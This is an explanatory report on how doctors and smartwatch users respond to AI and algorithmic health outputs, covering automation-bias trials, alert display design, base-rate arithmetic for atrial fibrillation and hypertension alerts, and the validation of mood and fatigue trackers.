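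Doctors do sometimes revise their first answers, though. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they either saw advice from GPT-4 or could ask it for advice, and they could then change their answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those shown a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those shown a Black female patient. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without the advice, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

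Much of the improvement came from the first question. Only 12% of the physicians initially gave the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department in 2023. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the physicians' most common mistake.

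Other evidence is mixed on whether doctors should see the output before or after making their own judgement. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions helped if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with either order than with conventional resources. The trials don't settle which order is better in general, so a hospital could reasonably ask doctors for their own judgement first where accepting a wrong output would do the most harm, and skip that step where a missed alert would be worse.

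### During or after the consultation

Output shown during a consultation can change what the doctor asks. If "pulmonary embolism" appears while the patient is in the room, for example, the doctor can ask about a recent flight or a swollen calf. Output shown afterwards doesn't affect the conversation, but the doctor may have to call the patient to follow it up. Reviewing a chatbot's notes the next morning, as g-AMIE's reviewers did, has the same limitation.

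Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested the first arrangement in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A language model played the patients from written cases, which the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed a changing differential diagnosis, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. The doctor submitted up to three diagnoses at the end of each consultation.

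The doctors' lists included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). This measure favors the assistant, because a doctor can list its suggestion third without believing it. The first diagnosis listed was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

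The study also checks for over-reliance unusually well. The assistant also ran during unassisted consultations with its suggestions hidden, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestions. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of assisted consultations and 38.8% of unassisted ones. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, the researchers might have attributed all of the 55.8% to doctors seeing the AI's output, although difficult cases evidently mislead doctors and models in similar ways.

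The remaining 17 points are evidence of over-reliance. This evidence is not conclusive (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19), but a study this small could easily miss a real effect. The 12.3-point gain in accuracy already accounts for any harm from over-reliance, because it covers the consultations in which the assistant was wrong.

Several features of the study probably make the assistant look better than it is. The unassisted doctors could not look anything up, which is not how they normally work. Models from the GPT-4o family both played the patients and powered the assistant, so the "patients" may have described their symptoms in a way that the assistant handled well. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues call the study a stress test and want trials in real clinics before anyone draws conclusions about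 routine care. They also did not test showing the same suggestions after the consultation, so it is still unknown whether interrupting the consultation helps or harms.

### Recommendation or description

The same model score can be presented as an instruction ("Call the police") or as a description ("this call has a risk of violence"). The user can simply accept or reject the instruction, but the description is only one fact, which they still have to weigh against everything else.

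Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) compared the two wordings in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public, who each read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line. Every call concerned a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied each man's race and religion, so the same emergency could involve a white man for one participant and a Black man for another.

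One group had no AI. The others saw output from either an unbiased model or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some of these participants saw a recommendation, and the rest saw either a flag for risk of violence or no flag.

Without AI, the clinicians showed no measurable bias. With biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With biased flags, the ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, neither of which differs reliably from 1.

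The confidence intervals for Black men overlap a good deal (1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations, 0.76 to 1.65 with flags), so those ratios alone are weak evidence that the wording matters. Better evidence comes from how closely clinicians followed the model. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.82 (95% confidence interval 1.81 to 4.40), while a biased flag multiplied them by 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33).

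Good advice also had less effect when presented as a flag. With the unbiased model, a recommendation multiplied the odds by 2.74 and a flag by 1.57. Describing a finding instead of recommending an action may therefore lower m and raise o. It is most suitable where clinicians can judge the case well without the model. A plain recommendation may be safer for a dose that should follow directly from a patient's weight.

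Choosing between the police and medical help isn't a diagnosis, and none of the work described here repeats the experiment with a diagnostic task such as reading chest X-rays. But the result held for both clinicians and the public, and clinical experience gave no clear protection against the biased recommendations.

### Confidence

A clinician who cannot check every output needs to know which ones to check. A confidence signal could help them choose, provided it is lower when the model is wrong.

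*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), posted in June, reports a randomised trial of such a signal. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light.

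The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points. The cues may therefore recover about half of that loss, though the doctors and the version of ChatGPT differed between the studies.

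In its registration of the trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences sets out how the signal would work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. If their ratings are c₁, c₂ and c₃, the signal is the mean:

C = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

The light depends on C, the mean of the models' confidence ratings. It is red if C is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if C is above that but below 100%, and green only if C is 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy is 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% give a mean of 75% and a red light, because the one low rating pulls the mean below the benchmark even though the other two are above it. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 92% give a mean of 94% and an orange light.

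Averaging works if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models gives high confidence to 20% of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be confident about the same wrong recommendation only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three err on the same cases, it will happen 20% of the time, and the second and third models add nothing. Models from different companies can still share errors because they learn from much of the same text. If a guideline changed a dose last month, all three may still recommend the old one. The doctor would then see agreement and have less reason to check.

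In this trial, GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the raters. It rated recommendations into which somebody else had inserted errors, and these may be easier for it to recognise than its own. In ordinary use, whatever led the model to give a wrong recommendation may well lead it to rate that recommendation as sound. The trial therefore probably overstates how often the light would turn red for an error the model made itself.

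The study also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have caused the gain. The score combines the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, the final diagnosis and the next steps. It doesn't show whether the doctors who saw the cues caught more of the planted errors or made better use of the sound recommendations.

A hospital could replace the models' ratings with a figure from its own records, such as "Of 100 patients here with a similar score, 60 had pneumonia." This figure is calibrated to the hospital's patients, and an error shared by three language models can't affect it. The hospital would need enough past cases with a reliable diagnosis, and would need to update the figure when the model or the patient population changed.

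### When explanations help

An explanation is supposed to let the clinician see when the model has reached its answer for a bad reason. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 US hospital clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They saw some predictions from a standard model and some from models with a built-in bias. Half also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

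| Model's predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased models lowered their accuracy, and adding heatmaps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of that loss, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

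One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. A clinician who spotted this could have discounted the prediction. But the ribs overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a coloured patch marking bone may look like one marking an infected lung.

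Heatmaps have done little better elsewhere. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, gave 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers X-rays of arms and hands. The participants judged each image, saw a heatmap, and later saw a verdict for the whole examination, "pathology" or "no pathology", with a percentage confidence. Both kinds of feedback generally improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong or when students were looking at images with a real abnormality. Because the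 heatmap always came first, the study can't cleanly compare the two.

The AI in that study had done well in the laboratory, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 clinical examinations. Nine of the 21 showed an abnormality, so a model that labeled every examination normal would have scored the same. The participants' trust appropriately fell during the study, but they still couldn't reliably tell which of the AI's outputs to ignore.

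### Lists and step-by-step reasoning

Language models can produce written explanations for their diagnoses, which a doctor can check against the patient's history. In the main experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI, while the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

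| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Gain over no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Followed a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

The figures are given as ranges because the researchers separated cases with a sound explanation from cases with a faulty one. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors, but their figures give that only limited support. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, those who saw the reasoning followed it in 94.0% of cases with faulty reasoning and 90.8% with sound reasoning. If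 they were checking the steps, one would expect them to follow it more often when the reasoning was sound.

Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis and 13 when it gave a list. The advantage of the reasoning format survived a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. On those cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. A current model would make fewer errors of this sort, but a hospital would still need to know which format helps doctors catch the ones that remain.

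The result for lists is more worrying, because a differential diagnosis is supposed to keep alternatives open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list look complete, so doctors stop thinking of conditions that aren't on it. The wrong diagnoses in that group may also have been ones radiologists would have reached by themselves, as often happened in the copilot simulation. Medical Economics (2025) reports a trial without AI in which offering doctors two to four suitable treatments made them more willing to move away from the default. All of those options were reasonable, and a list can only help in that way if it includes the right answer.

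### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

An explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations. Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. It then gives 720 convincing explanations for right answers and 160 for wrong ones. A doctor who finds an explanation convincing should raise their confidence in the answer from 80% to only 82% (720 out of 880). If the explanation makes the doctor feel nearly certain, it has done harm. If only 30% of the wrong answers came with convincing explanations, the doctor could justifiably be 92% confident (720 out of 780).

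Language models are good at producing convincing explanations for both right and wrong answers. If a model's answer is pneumonia, its explanation will usually support pneumonia, mentioning the fever and leaving out the swollen ankles. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, even when the reasoning in it is sound. A doctor may think they have checked the answer when they have only checked that the explanation makes sense.

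Doctors do mark down a model's answer when its reasoning is visibly bad. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected a model's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained fabrications, and they ranked its final answer first in only one. Errors are harder to catch when the output is coherent, as when g-AMIE's note left out abdominal pain. *AI Consilium* recommends evaluating persuasiveness separately from correctness. A hospital could do this by asking doctors to rate how persuasive they find explanations for answers it already knows are wrong.

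### A pneumonia alert, rewritten

Suppose an 82-year-old man comes to an emergency department breathless and with swollen ankles. When the doctor opens his chest X-ray, it is covered by a window with the text "PNEUMONIA. Confidence 94%. Start antibiotics." A heatmap and a large "Accept" button appear below the text. To disagree, the doctor has to fill in a form. The details here and in the rewritten version are invented.

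| Field | Poor display | Rewritten display | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Covers the X-ray as it opens | Appears beside the X-ray once the doctor has noted a first impression | Judgement; trials have found benefits from both orders |
| Main message | "Start antibiotics" | "Shadow in the lower right lung. Pneumonia is a possible cause." | Trial support from Adam and colleagues, though not for a diagnosis |
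| Probability | "Confidence 94%" | "Of 100 patients here with a similar score, 60 had pneumonia" | Judgement, from the argument for calibration |
| Caution signal | None | The model's test accuracy, and an orange light with a percentage for this case | Trial support from Qazi and colleagues for the two cues together |
| Explanation | Heatmap | "For: shadow on X-ray, temperature 38.2°C. Against: swollen ankles, no cough." | Partial trial support: heatmaps did not rescue clinicians from biased models, and written reasoning helped in one experiment; listing evidence against is judgement |
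| Alternatives | None | "Heart failure could also explain this" | Judgement; a list of five may do harm |
| Known limits | None | "The model did not use blood tests. It over-diagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80." | Judgement |
| Response | One click to accept, a form to disagree | One click for either, with an optional comment | Judgement |

The warning about patients over 80 is probably the most useful line for this man, although no trial described here tested a warning like it. The hospital can write it only if someone has audited the model's performance by age.

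A softer message, an orange light and a list of reasons for doubt might each be sensible alone, but together they could lead a doctor to ignore a correct alert and leave pneumonia untreated. Before replacing the old window, the hospital could test both versions with its own doctors on past X-rays with established diagnoses, including some that the model got wrong. If doctors follow fewer wrong alerts (m falls) but dismiss more correct ones (o rises), the hospital has to weigh delayed antibiotics against missed cases of heart failure.

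## Consumer health alerts and the arithmetic of rare conditions

Smartwatch alerts go mostly to people with no symptoms and no doctor present. These people are less likely to be ill than patients in a clinic, so the alerts have a lower positive predictive value.

Suppose a model detects atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A cardiology clinic uses it on patients with palpitations, 30% of whom have AF. A company then puts the same model in a watch, and 3% of the wearers have AF. The table uses these invented figures to show the model's results for 1,000 people in each group.

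| | Clinic (30% have AF) | Watch wearers (3% have AF) |
|---|---|---|
| AF, alert | 240 | 24 |
| AF, no alert | 60 | 6 |
| No AF, alert | 70 | 97 |
| No AF, no alert | 630 | 873 |
| Chance of AF after an alert | 77% | 20% |
| Chance of AF without an alert | 8.7% | 0.7% |

The model detects four in five cases of AF in both settings. But 970 of the watch wearers do not have AF, and a tenth of them get a false alarm, which makes about 97 false alarms compared with 24 correct alerts.

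The absence of an alert becomes more reliable as the condition becomes rarer. In the clinic, about one in 11 people without an alert has AF, compared with fewer than one in 100 watch wearers without an alert. False alerts are therefore the main problem for a rare condition, while missed cases may be the main problem for a common one. Smartwatches now screen for both AF, which is rare among their users, and high blood pressure, which is common.

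### Heart-rhythm alerts

The Apple Watch detects the pulse at the wrist with a light sensor. In 2021 Apple submitted test results for the second version of its rhythm alert to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Innolitics' *IRNF App* reproduces the summary. The main analysis covered 432 people who wore a watch and an ECG patch, which records the heart's electrical activity, for up to 13 days. The patch showed atrial fibrillation (AF) in 140 of them, and the watch alerted 124 of those, a sensitivity of 88.6%. Of the 292 people without AF, 290 got no alert, a specificity of 99.3%.

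In that study, 124 of 126 alerts were correct, but almost a third of the participants had AF. If only 1% of wearers had it, about 56% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Even that figure is uncertain, because the specificity is based on two false alarms out of 292. The true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.5%, which at 1% prevalence would give a positive predictive value from 90% down to 26%. For a rare condition, a small error in specificity matters far more than a small error in sensitivity, and a company needs thousands of healthy participants to measure specificity well.

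Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the setting. The review *Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes a different algorithm that analysed Apple Watch data. Its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 90.2% among patients having cardioversion, a procedure to reset the heart's rhythm. Both were below 68% among outpatients who reported having AF.

The Apple Heart Study, which Apple funded, tested the first version of the alert on ordinary users. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reports that 2,161 of 419,297 participants (0.52%) got an alert over a median of 117 days. The study offered those who got an alert a video visit and an ECG patch. Of the 450 who returned a usable patch, 34% had atrial fibrillation (AF) while wearing it. When someone wearing a patch got another alert, the ECG showed AF at that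 moment 84% of the time.

Neither percentage is the chance that a first alert is right. AF can come and go, and people put the patch on an average of 13 days after the alert, so some of the other 66% may have had AF that stopped before they wore it. The 84% comes from people who had already had one alert, so they were more likely to have AF than the average wearer. The chance for a first alert may lie between the two, but only about a fifth of those alerted returned a usable patch, and they may not be typical.

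Alerts were much more common at older ages. MobiHealthNews' *Apple Heart Study results* gives a rate of 0.16% for participants under 40 and more than 3% for those over 65. The patch found AF in 35% of alerted participants aged 65 or over, almost the same as in the whole alerted group, even though AF is more common in older people and their alerts would therefore be expected to be right more often. The estimate is imprecise (97.5% confidence interval 27% to 43%). Older people may also have more of the harmless extra beats that can set off an alert, which would lower specificity as prevalence rises.

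### Blood-pressure alerts

The FDA cleared Apple's hypertension alert in September 2025. The watch cannot measure blood pressure, so a model checks 30 days of pulse data for patterns that suggest hypertension. In the main trial, according to the FDA's summary (2025), participants also used a home blood-pressure cuff, and hypertension meant an average of at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic. The alert had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%.

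The low sensitivity still met the trial's preset goal. PMDA, the Japanese regulator, reports goals of 30% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity, which suggests that Apple accepted many missed cases to keep false alarms down. By PMDA's count, 343 participants got an alert, and 243 of them had hypertension. Of the 1,516 who got no alert, 331 also had hypertension.

University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) gives estimates from an analysis in *JAMA* that applied the trial's results to a national survey of US adults who were unaware of having high blood pressure.

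| Group | Chance of hypertension before | After an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

For someone under 30, a hypertension alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. For someone 60 or over, an alert is usually right, but a person who gets no alert still has about a one in three chance of having hypertension.

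These percentages are based on the same sensitivity and specificity for every group. In the FDA summary, the alert caught a larger share of cases among people aged 60 or over but also raised more false alarms. Accounting for these differences would probably narrow the gap between the 47% and the 81%.

The survey represents 127 million adults, according to ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*. If they all wore the watch, the overall figures imply that about 15 million people with hypertension would get an alert, 22 million with hypertension would not, and 7 million others would get a false alert.

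### No alert is also a result

A year without a hypertension alert is itself a result, and for a 65-year-old it should lower the estimated risk of hypertension only from 45% to 34%. That is no reason to skip a blood-pressure check, though someone who has had the alerts switched on all year may reasonably conclude that their blood pressure is fine.

The watch may also have had too little data to judge. This happened to 83 people in PMDA's table, 15 of whom had hypertension, and they would have received no alert, just like someone whose data looked normal. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues explain in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (2025) that the first version of the AF alert analysed one minute of pulse every two hours, and more often once it found an irregular rhythm. It needed five irregular samples out of six to notify the wearer, so it could easily miss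 a short episode or one that occurred while the wearer was moving.

Cardiac Rhythm News' *Apple Heart study finds low rates of AF notification* describes a survey at the end of the Apple Heart Study. A new diagnosis of AF was reported by 404 of the 929 people who had received an alert and 3,070 of the 293,015 who had not. About 99% of the people without an alert therefore reported no new diagnosis, yet that group accounted for about 88% of the reported diagnoses. A reassuring percentage can thus coexist with thousands of missed cases. The survey can't establish the alert's sensitivity, because patients reported their own diagnoses and in some of them the AF may have started after the monitoring ended.

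The FDA's approved wording for the hypertension feature states that users who receive no notification may still have hypertension. But users see such a warning during setup, when they may not read it, and get no reminder later. The *JAMA* researchers worry that false reassurance will discourage people from having their blood pressure measured with a cuff. They calculated probabilities and did not observe behaviour, so it is unclear how often this happens.

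### What follows an alert

More than half of the people who got an alert in the Apple Heart Study (1,216 of 2,161) never started the first video visit, according to MedTech Dive, though some may have seen their own doctor instead. Among the 1,376 who answered a survey 90 days after their alert, 57% had contacted a health care provider outside the study. Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) reports that, of the people who had done so, 28% started a new medicine, 33% got a referral to a specialist and 36% had more tests. Much of this care was presumably appropriate, since many of these people did have AF, but the survey doesn't separate their care from the care that followed false alarms.

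False alarms also use up tests that other patients need. Johnson and colleagues estimate that if 0.8% of the world's 560 million users of such watches got an alert and each wore a patch for a week, there would be 31 million days of ECG recordings to analyse. Between 15% and 24% of people who have had a stroke have AF, but stroke patients often get less monitoring than guidelines recommend. If a clinic gives its last patch to a healthy 35-year-old with an alert, a stroke patient may have to wait.

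### Do the alerts make people anxious?

*Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024), a study led by Lindsay Rosman of the University of North Carolina, compared 83 people with atrial fibrillation who used a wearable with 89 who didn't. The users reported more preoccupation with their symptoms and more concern about their treatment. Over nine months they also had more ECGs, heart ultrasounds and ablations, which destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop the abnormal rhythm. One in five users felt anxious and always contacted a doctor when they got an irregular-rhythm alert.

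UNC Health's press release, *Wearable Devices Can Increase Health Anxiety* (2024), claims that the study by Rosman and colleagues shows wearables can "significantly amplify anxiety". The study's design can't show this, because people who already worry about their heart, or who have more symptoms, may be more likely to buy a watch and would also visit doctors more often without one. The researchers matched users with similar non-users before comparing their care, but matching can only account for measured differences. They call for randomised studies.

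The one-in-five figure is better evidence of an effect, because the anxiety was a response to the alerts. But it doesn't show how anxious the same people would have been if they had felt their heart racing and had no watch to check. They had also all been diagnosed with AF already, and Apple's rhythm alert is meant for people who haven't been.

*False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* reports that people who got false alerts rated their physical health lower, and that the decline was larger for those who got more alerts. It describes the alerts as the cause. However, people with more irregular heartbeats could both feel worse and get more alerts, so the larger decline with more alerts is weaker evidence of causation than such a pattern usually is. *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients* (Mensah Otabil, Dai and colleagues,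 2023) reports a favourable association with the same weakness, since patients who feel well may use the watch more.

It is reasonable to believe that alerts frighten some people, but nobody has yet run the randomised trial needed to tell how much anxiety they add overall. Such a trial could give every participant a watch and switch on the alerts for half of them.

### What early detection is worth

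An alert can reach people who would never have made an appointment. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, and AF often has none. Some of the 404 people in the Apple Heart Study who reported a new diagnosis after an alert would otherwise have learned of their AF much later, perhaps from a stroke. *Wearable health monitoring* describes a Chinese study of a Huawei watch in which doctors diagnosed AF in 227 of the 262 people who followed up their alert. Another 162 people with alerts did not follow up.

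The blood-pressure alert is fairly easy to justify because it prompts people to use a cuff, which is cheap and painless, and doctors know how to treat high blood pressure. Adam Bress, senior author on the *JAMA* analysis, thinks it is good if the alert leads people to get properly measured and treated.

Finding AF early is less clearly useful. Anticoagulants, drugs that prevent strokes in AF, also cause bleeding, and many of the younger people watches identify have too low a stroke risk to benefit. In November 2025, Johnson and colleagues knew of no prospective data showing that treating AF found by a wearable helps patients. They contrast this with STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial that invited people aged 75 or 76 to record their own ECG twice a day for two weeks. Screening reduced a combined measure of stroke, other clots, bleeding and death. The people most likely to benefit from an alert are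 therefore probably older than the typical smartwatch owner.

### What a second test or a few questions can add

In the invented example, 121 of 1,000 watch wearers got an alert, and 24 of them had AF. Suppose all 121 wear an ECG patch with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It will be positive for about 22 of the 24 people with AF and 5 of the 97 without it, so a positive result raises the probability of AF from 20% to 82%. A negative result lowers it to 2.5%, close to the 3% before the alert.

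A clinician's questions work in the same way. The calculation is easiest with odds, the number of people with the condition for each person without it:

odds after = odds before × (share of people with the condition who have the finding / share of people without it who have the finding)

The odds after the alert are 24 to 97. Suppose the wearer tells a doctor about sudden spells of fluttering in the chest, and such spells are three times as common in people with AF. The odds become 72 to 97, a probability of 43%. If the wearer's answers are three times as common in people without AF, the odds fall to 8 to 97, a probability of 8%. The doctor might order a patch in both cases, but could reasonably treat the first as more urgent.

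This arithmetic assumes that the second piece of evidence doesn't share the first one's errors, but another alert from the same watch may well share them. In its main trial, the hypertension feature gave a false alarm to 7.7% of people without hypertension in one 30-day period. If the periods were independent, about 38% would get at least one false alarm over six of them. In a two-year study with six such periods, described in the FDA summary, only 13.6% did, and most of them got their first alert in the first month. The watch seems to misread some people repeatedly. Fewer people therefore get false alarms than independence would predict, but a second alert also adds less evidence than the formula would suggest.

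A cuff measures blood pressure differently, so it is less likely to repeat the watch's error. According to AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, the alert encourages users to take their blood pressure at home for seven days and then consult a doctor. Users can take these readings without an appointment, and the doctor then has a week of data to interpret.

A similar arrangement worked reasonably well for rhythm alerts in Michigan. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* (Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues, 2023) followed 86 people who had received an irregular-rhythm alert, most of them from a blood-pressure cuff that also checks the pulse. Of the 76 the team could assess, 32 reported mild or moderate anxiety about the alert. Fifty-nine people recorded ECGs on an Apple Watch at home for a clinician to review, and only five needed a seven-day monitor. The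 team counted five cases of atrial fibrillation at the time, including two that patients' own doctors had diagnosed, and medical records showed one more over the next three years.

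## Mood and fatigue trackers

A person who gets a hypertension alert can check it with a blood pressure cuff, but no similar device exists for low mood or fatigue. Someone who gets an alert for either can only compare it with how they feel, and reading the alert may already have changed how they feel.

Many people use mood trackers. Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions*, cite a survey in which 41.6% of people with bipolar disorder used an app to help manage their mood or sleep. Bipolar disorder causes episodes of depression and of mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy.

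### From sensor data to a score

Many trackers combine passive sensing with data that the user enters. One is MONARCA, a Danish system for people with bipolar disorder that later became a product called Monsenso. Patients enter their mood, sleep, stress, alcohol and medicines every day while the phone collects sensor data, according to *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Kyster and colleagues, 2023). The passive measures in *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions* included estimates of physical activity, based on how often the phone switched between cell towers, and of social activity, based on calls and text messages.

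Each kind of data has a plausible link to mood or fatigue, and also has other explanations.

| Data | Possible link | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Daily self-report | How the user feels | A bad journey home, or a habit of entering the same number |
| Sleep, estimated from stillness and pulse | Depression can shorten or lengthen sleep | A new baby, a night shift, or lying awake without moving |
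| Movement | People often do less when depressed or exhausted | A sprained ankle, or a phone left on the desk |
| Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats | It often falls under physical or mental strain | Alcohol, an infection or hard training |
| Voice | Speech may become slower and flatter | A cold, or speaking a second language |
| Typing | Slower typing and more corrections may reflect poor concentration | A new phone, or typing on a bus |

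Software reduces the raw data to features, such as hours of sleep or number of calls. A mood tracker typically feeds these into a model trained on data from people who also completed mood questionnaires or interviews. A fatigue or "readiness" tracker often compares today's features with the user's recent average.

A simple readiness score could work as follows. For each feature, the software calculates z, the difference between today's value and the usual value, divided by the usual day-to-day spread. It then combines the results:

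score = 70 + 10 × (z for heart-rate variability + z for sleep − z for resting pulse) / 3

Pulse is subtracted in this invented score because a high resting pulse counts as a bad sign. Suppose the tired 41-year-old woman has just become anaemic, and the three features' usual spreads are 10 milliseconds, one hour and four beats, respectively.

| | Today | Usual before the anaemia | Usual two months later |
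|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate variability | 35 ms | 50 ms | 37 ms |
| Sleep | 6 hours | 7 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Resting pulse | 66 | 60 | 65 |
| Score for today's values | | 57 | 68 |

At first the score is 57, well below her usual 70. Two months later, identical overnight data produce a score of 68 because the software now compares them with two months of illness. Her score is nearly back to normal, but she is still anaemic. A personal baseline is useful for detecting sudden changes but poor for detecting slow ones, and thyroid disease, anaemia and depression often develop slowly.

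### Why validation is hard

There is no objective test for fatigue, so developers have to compare a tracker's score with what people report, and one person's "6 out of 10" may be another's "8". A company can show that its watch measures the pulse accurately without showing that the readiness score reflects how tired the wearer is.

Mood has better reference standards, though they still depend on what patients report. BipoSense, a German study of bipolar disorder, used an unusually careful one. *Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters to differentiate affective episodes* describes how patients kept a daily diary for a year while their phones recorded their activity, communication and phone use. Every two weeks, an expert interviewed them to establish whether they had been depressed or manic over the previous 14 days. Each patient therefore has at most 26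 expert assessments for a year of continuous phone data. To train a model that estimates mood on a given day, researchers still have to use the diary or assume that each assessment applies to the whole fortnight.

Errors in these labels limit what an accuracy test can show. If a questionnaire puts 15% of people in the wrong category, a tracker that was always right would score only 85%, while one that matched the questionnaire's categories, mistakes included, would score 100%.

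The categories may also be part of the problem. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 102 people, including clinicians, developers, ethicists, and adolescent patients and their caregivers. Many of the professionals doubted that the clinical assessments used to validate such tools capture how symptoms vary between cultures and over time. Developers also said that consumer devices differ in quality and that people use them inconsistently, so a model may fail with new devices or users. These are informed opinions, and the study did not measure how often models fail.

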